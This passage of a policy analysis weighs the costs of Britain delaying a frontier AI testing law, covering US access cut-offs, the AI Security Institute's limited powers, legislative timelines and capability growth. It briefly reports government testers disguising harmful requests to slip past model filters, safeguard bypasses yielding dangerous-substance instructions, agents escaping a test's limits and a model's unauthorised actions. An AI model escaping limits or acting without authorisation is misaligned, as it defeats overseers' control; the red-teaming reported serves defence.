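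Eighteen days is short, but companies had no time to prepare. SC Media UK reports that Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because its software developers in Canada had lost access. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, told the magazine that export controls on goods such as computer chips generally set out the restrictions in advance, so businesses can arrange their contracts around them. A British testing law would also have given companies warning, since Parliament would have debated it for months.

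The cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee of the House of Commons concluded within a week of the models' return that the American restrictions showed even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies. In its July report, summarised in MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026), the committee also said the government had no framework for technology partnerships. It wanted a clear strategy on sovereign capabilities, meaning technology that a country controls itself.

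### Losing early access without a law

The officials' fear for AISI also partly came true, and again no British law was involved. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

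The EU has the binding rules that Britain lacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not have Mythos 5.1 either. Britain's decision not to legislate gave it no visible advantage in this case, though one model is a very small sample and ENISA does a different job from AISI.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the report "just the start of what is to come". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he thinks any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years is unserious. If he is right, a developer's willingness to share models with London depends mainly on American security policy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also suggests that the June order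 may be only the first of its kind.

There is reason to be less gloomy, since the government restored access in under three weeks and Anthropic has asked for a durable, transparent process, set out in law, to replace orders like the one it received. But the American vetting system remains unsettled (see "Waiting for United States policy to settle"), and Bove describes relations between Anthropic and the administration as a fragile truce.

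### Which risk postponement reduces

Postponing the frontier bill can reduce only the risk from British rules. It does not protect against a decision in Washington, and the June order made no exception for allies or for countries without AI laws.

How much postponement would help British customers depends heavily on the design of the law, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers make four major releases a year, and a British testing duty would delay one in ten of them by 30 days. British customers would then spend an average of 12 days a year waiting for a model that Americans already had. Suppose there is also an even chance each year of another 18-day American cut-off, which adds an average of nine days. Postponement would prevent the 12 days of delay but not the nine. If AISI tested models before launch, as it did with Fable 5, the testing duty would cause almost no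 delay, and postponement would gain British customers very little.

Delayed access to a new model and sudden loss of an existing one are not equally harmful. A delay caused by British law would affect only British customers, who would fall behind their foreign competitors, whereas for the first two weeks in June Americans had lost the models as well. That is a fair point in Reynolds's favour. However, customers waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, while those who lose a model without notice may find that their own products stop working.

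Reynolds could answer that the example leaves out the worst case, in which a major developer leaves Britain for good. Even if that were unlikely, it could outweigh many 30-day delays. But he named no company that had threatened to leave. OpenAI says it supports binding British rules for the most capable developers, and Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Anthropic was writing about American law, so its position is only indirect evidence, but neither position suggests that the company would leave a country over a test. Meta's record is more concerning because it delayed or withheld releases more often than the other three.

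Britain had no frontier AI law in June or September 2026 and lost access to foreign models both times. Ministers might also hope that holding off on a law earns goodwill in Washington, but so far it has a poor record of protecting access, whatever it does for trade.

Other measures would reduce the risk of the United States cutting off access. The University of Surrey publicised a paper that recommends negotiating guarantees of access between governments, since a commercial contract with Anthropic did not protect against the Commerce Department. It also recommends investing in the AI capability that a mid-sized country can afford, particularly skilled people, and continuing to pay for basic security, which stops many attacks whatever model the attacker uses. British organisations could also keep a second supplier, or run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and use without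 the developer, because Washington cannot switch off a copy on a British server.

Reynolds wants a "sovereign capability" built around British firms, which is close to what the science committee asked for. If Narayan is right that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build the most powerful systems, this capability will not replace American frontier models soon. Building it would not require Britain to postpone a testing law.

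Postponement does not remove all of the British risk. Data protection law, the main cause of past delays, still applies. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the international talks finish. The cyber bill could also give ministers powers over foreign developers that supply essential services. A developer that disliked those powers could refuse to supply critical services while still selling to everyone else. That would deprive the organisations attackers most want to reach of the best defensive tools.

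## What delay costs safety oversight

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, before Labour had promised a frontier bill, and the institute went on testing models while ministers put the law off. A government can hire testers without an Act of Parliament, so the delay harmed oversight less than it might have. But the testers have no legal power over the companies whose models they examine.

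### What AISI does without a law

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers now lend it models before launch. Its staff check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon, and try to get around the model's safeguards. The minister, Lloyd, told the Lords in June 2026 that AISI had tested over 30 models in two and a half years, according to Hansard. AISI passes its findings to the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre.

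Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, put AISI's funding at £80 million a year in her speech of 5 December 2026. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she compared this with global AI spending, of which it is 0.004%. What a developer spends on one model is a better comparison, because much of the global total buys chips and buildings, and a testing body does not need a budget on the scale of the industry it tests. £80 million is about $107 million, roughly a tenth of the $1 billion that Dario Amodei expected a leading model to cost in 2024.

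In October 2026, the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, the money would increase AISI's budget by half. Money has not been the main difficulty, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI recruits leading technical people despite paying less than companies do, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

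Developers have acted on some of its findings. Lloyd said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their safeguards as a result. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how British and American government testers disguised harmful requests so that its filters missed them, and built a system that improved such attacks automatically. Anthropic used the results to repair the filters. Neither the minister nor the company is neutral, though, and developers have more reason to publicise fixes than warnings they ignored, so the public record probably makes the arrangement look more effective than it is.

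AISI had no legal right to Mythos Preview when Anthropic restricted access to the model in spring 2026. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that AISI was nonetheless the only non-American government organisation to receive it for safety testing.

### What AISI cannot do

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, decide how long its own staff may examine it, order changes or stop a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

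No other British body fills the gap. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan, the AI minister, which regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design. He could think of only one example, the conditions that data law places on automated decisions (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Elsewhere, he said, regulators mostly check compliance after release.

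In Lords questions on 16 June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways around Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch that month, including some that might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway, and wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay such launches. The minister did not dispute the account, but replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on precautions. The American cut-off three days after the launch was crude, but Britain had no equivalent power.

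This does not mean that Anthropic should have held the model back. Chi Onwurah, an MP, reminded Narayan in February that AISI's testers had got past the safeguards of every system in their December 2025 report. A rule that any bypass stops a release would have blocked all of those systems. Someone has to decide how serious a flaw must be to stop a release, and the business committee puts the lack of such thresholds first among its ten gaps. If a law let AISI block releases without setting a threshold, developers would not know which models they could release, the same kind of uncertainty the investor faces in earlier sections.

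### When access failed

Access to models became a public problem well before 2026. By May 2024, six months after developers had agreed to submit new models for testing, Politico was reporting that AISI could not get some of them before release. Computer Weekly describes the concern this caused among MPs on the science committee. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models (Wired-Gov). Naming developers takes little effort and needs no law, and it might have worked on companies that care about their reputation.

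The failures of September 2026 differed because at least some of the reluctance came from Washington. After Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, the White House asked for American review to come before AISI's. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". Mythos 5.1 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

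A later test is less useful than an earlier one. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in earlier rounds AISI tested unfinished safeguards while Anthropic could still change them before launch. It also notes that AISI missed pre-release testing of the successor to Mythos 5, whose unauthorised actions it had flagged only weeks earlier.

A testing law would probably have prevented this in 2024, because the obstacle seems to have been the companies. It is much less clear that one would have done so in September 2026. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so a duty tied to British sales would not have covered it. Such a duty could have covered Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model and is on general release. A legal duty in Britain would also have given a developer stronger grounds for refusing a request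 from the White House. But if the US government had turned the request into an export control, the developer could not have obeyed both governments, and Britain would have gone without the model.

The episode undermines one argument for leaving AISI as it is. In February Narayan told MPs and peers that AISI's access was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to reform the institute's design to improve that access. Seven months later the access depended on a decision in Washington. Quartz (2026) reports that in July Anthropic promised wider early access to "designated government partners", but Anthropic chooses those partners and can leave AISI out.

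### How long a law takes

Lord Harper, a Conservative, warned the Lords against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other internet services, and "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time". That Act took almost seven and a half years to get from the first consultation paper, in October 2017, to the first enforceable safety duties, in March 2025. The government published its white paper in April 2019, introduced the bill in March 2022 and got it through Parliament in October 2023. Ofcom, the regulator, then had to write codes of practice and consult on them before the first duties could be enforced.

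| Law | First proposal | Passed | First safety duties enforceable | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act (Britain) | April 2019 | October 2023 | March 2025 | 5 years 11 months |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models (EU) | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| SB 53 (California) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |

California acted quickly because its law is narrow and required little that was new. The Online Safety Act took longer because it applies to a very large number of services and raises hard questions about speech. A British testing duty would fall between the two, and two years from the bill's introduction to the first compulsory test seems a fair guess.

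The case against ministers also depends on how quickly the frontier bill would have taken effect. If they had introduced it by Christmas 2024, as planned, and it had moved at the Online Safety Act's pace, it would have passed in July 2026. Its first duties would have applied from December 2027, too late for any of the failures described above. At roughly California's pace, it would have been in force by early 2026. The delay certainly means that the legislative process has not begun. A bill introduced in mid-2027 would bind developers in mid-2029 on the two-year guess, and in mid-2030 at the Online Safety Act's pace.

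### How far models move in that time

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of their progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

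In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months it therefore grows by a factor of:

2^(t / 3.6)

If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold during a 12-month delay and about 100-fold over two years. Over 17 months, the time between the Online Safety Act's passage and its first enforceable duties, it would grow 26-fold. A horizon of 27 hours, the longest METR measured in a public model in November 2026, would then become about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work.

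The last figure is too uncertain to plan on. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and took 20 months to reach 27 hours, or one doubling every 4.2 months. (METR has since moved to newer, harder tasks, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.) The trend could slow or stop. The measure also has limits that matter for safety. Most people would not leave a model that fails half the time alone with an important job, and its horizon at 90% reliability is shorter. Unlike a lot of real work, the tasks have answers that METR can check. A longer horizon in software bears fairly directly on hacking, which is mostly software work, but it does not show that a model has become more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

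A regulator also doesn't need to grow tenfold because a model's time horizon does, but the comparison matters because a government that starts drafting rules now is writing them for models nobody has seen. Officials who built a test around one-hour tasks in March 2025 would have found by late 2026 that the best models passed nearly all of it. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that the speed of the technology relative to the institutions that have to respond keeps her up at night.

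Open-weight models shorten the time further. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its website that recent Chinese open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI can test open models without permission, but usually only after release, and as Metreweli said in Doha, "released models cannot be recalled". Early access to a closed American model shows Britain what anyone will soon be able to download. If AISI gets a model a month before launch, it has five to eight months to warn British organisations before open models catch up. If it has to wait for the launch, it loses a month, which is between an eighth and a fifth of that time.

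### What Britain could not build while it waited

Delay has set back staffing least, because AISI already exists and has been testing models since 2023. A frontier AI law could use that team from the start, whereas Ofcom had to build up much of its expertise in a new field when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act.

A voluntary tester sends its findings to the developer and discusses them, but a tester with legal powers has to publish what it will examine, meet a deadline, treat companies alike and defend its decision if one of them goes to court. AISI gets plenty of practice at testing but none at making decisions that a company might challenge. It would need practice runs before it could make such decisions well, and those cannot begin until its powers are decided.

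The incident records are probably the least recoverable loss. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, and the chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what reporting rules applied. The letter, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dealt with a case that newspapers had already covered widely. A regulator would learn more from the ones that nobody reports. (The cyber bill would bring in some reports, mainly from companies that run essential services.)

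If serious incidents happen at random and a regulator records four in a year, the standard error of the estimated yearly rate is about 50% of the rate. With three years of records and twelve incidents, it falls to about 29%. Officials therefore need several years of records to tell whether incidents are becoming more common, and companies are unlikely to reconstruct the records for years lost to delay. California has required incident reports since January 2026, so Britain may end up learning about incidents from whatever the Americans choose to share.

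### The case for leaving it voluntary

The best argument for the government's approach is AISI's record. Lord Young said that Anthropic's referral of Mythos to AISI showed that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. He has a point about Anthropic, but companies that already cooperate don't need a law to make them do so. Lord Watson had said earlier in the same debate that a "more blindly profit-driven company" might not behave the same way.

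Legal requirements might also weaken developers' existing cooperation with AISI (the section "Access to foreign AI models" covers the fear that AISI would lose its early access). A statute could require a developer to hand over a finished model, but it could less easily make engineers share unfinished safeguards and discuss their weaknesses frankly, which is where AISI seems to have been most useful. It is unknown how much of this cooperation a law would end. Drug companies talk to their regulators in detail, but they do so because they cannot sell their drugs otherwise.

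Legislating sooner also risks writing the wrong tests into law. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. METR's difficulty in measuring the newest models is further evidence of this problem. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, told the Lords she did not want hurried emergency legislation and proposed a commission like Mary Warnock's on embryology. That commission led to a respected regulator, but it started work in 1982 and reported in 1984, and Parliament did not pass the resulting Act until 1990.

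The worry that tests will become outdated is a weak reason to have no Act, because Parliament could keep the tests out of it. The Act could say which developers must submit their models, and when, and leave AISI to choose and update the tests. It would also take much less time to draft than a list of dangerous capabilities, which would need rewriting within a year or two.

### Proposals for a legal footing

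Labour once planned to go further. In its reply to the science committee, it promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, partly to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes reports that the frontier bill would make AISI an arm's-length body and make companies' existing safety commitments binding. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister replied with the point-of-use argument that Lloyd later repeated to the Lords (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In an April 2026 written answer on AI safety, Narayan described AISI's role as building evidence to inform the government's decisions.

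Lord Tarassenko's proposal revives half of the original plan. He drafted a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that would test models before and after release and advise ministers and Parliament, but it did not come up in the ballot for debating time. He feared that a future government with President Trump's view of AI could repurpose AISI or close it overnight. Events in July 2026 gave that fear some support, when Burnham's government moved AISI to a new unit within days of taking office. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, but a later government's changes might not.

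Independence would probably also make AISI easier to hold to account. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. But the bill, as Tarassenko described it, would protect AISI from British ministers and do little to make developers cooperate. It would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. The bill is still worth having, and developers seem to have little reason to object because it would give them no new duty.

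The parliamentary call of September 2026 is much broader. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers discrimination, privacy and redress as well as testing before release. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions. Many of these may be good ideas, but as a way to get frontier models tested, a bill of that size looks a lot like the Online Safety Act, with dozens of interests to satisfy and years of codes to write. A government that wanted the testing duty soon would be wise to pass it separately.

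Metreweli, by contrast, appealed for independent testing before release by developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", in Constantin's summary, and included open-weight models. No British law could require that in Shanghai. Her speech is good evidence that Britain's security services think testing before release is worth having, but weaker evidence that they want Parliament to require it. Reynolds could consistently share her aim and oppose a statute. He would then need another way to get reluctant developers to agree to testing, and he offered none beyond the hope of an agreement through the G20.

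### Whether oversight reassures investors

Safety oversight might also help investment, which delay is meant to protect. A government that can test models itself should be less likely to panic and impose sudden, harsh rules, which investors fear more than modest ones.

In the £100 million example with a decision four years away, the fear of an emergency law after an incident was enough to make the company wait. If competent testing removed that fear, the company would build. This assumes that testing either prevents the incident or calms the reaction to it. There is reason to doubt the second, because in June 2026 the American government shut off Fable 5 without warning even though it had its own testers at CAISI.

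The other possible benefit is commercial and would come through the AI assurance industry, which Cavanaugh and Singer link to AISI. The business committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of assurance, and ministers list AI trust and assurance among five priorities for sovereign AI. A bank that can buy a credible check on a model has one less reason to hesitate before using it, which also gives the model supplier's investors a little more certainty.

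The evidence for any of this is thin. Much of the industry would probably exist without AISI, and the industry's 12,500 jobs do not show that AISI led anyone to invest more in data centres or start-ups. One possible test is whether assurance firms in the ten other countries with AISI-like bodies grew faster after those bodies were set up than firms in similar countries without one. Faster growth would be some reason to credit the institutes, but the test would be weak because it covers only ten countries, which all chose to act within a few years of each other.

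The link from AISI to data centre investment is weaker still, because an investor choosing between Britain and Norway can use AISI's published findings in either country. Its private findings go to the developers and the British government. Assurance firms are the most likely to gain from having AISI nearby, since they can hire its former staff and build on the evaluation tools it gives away.
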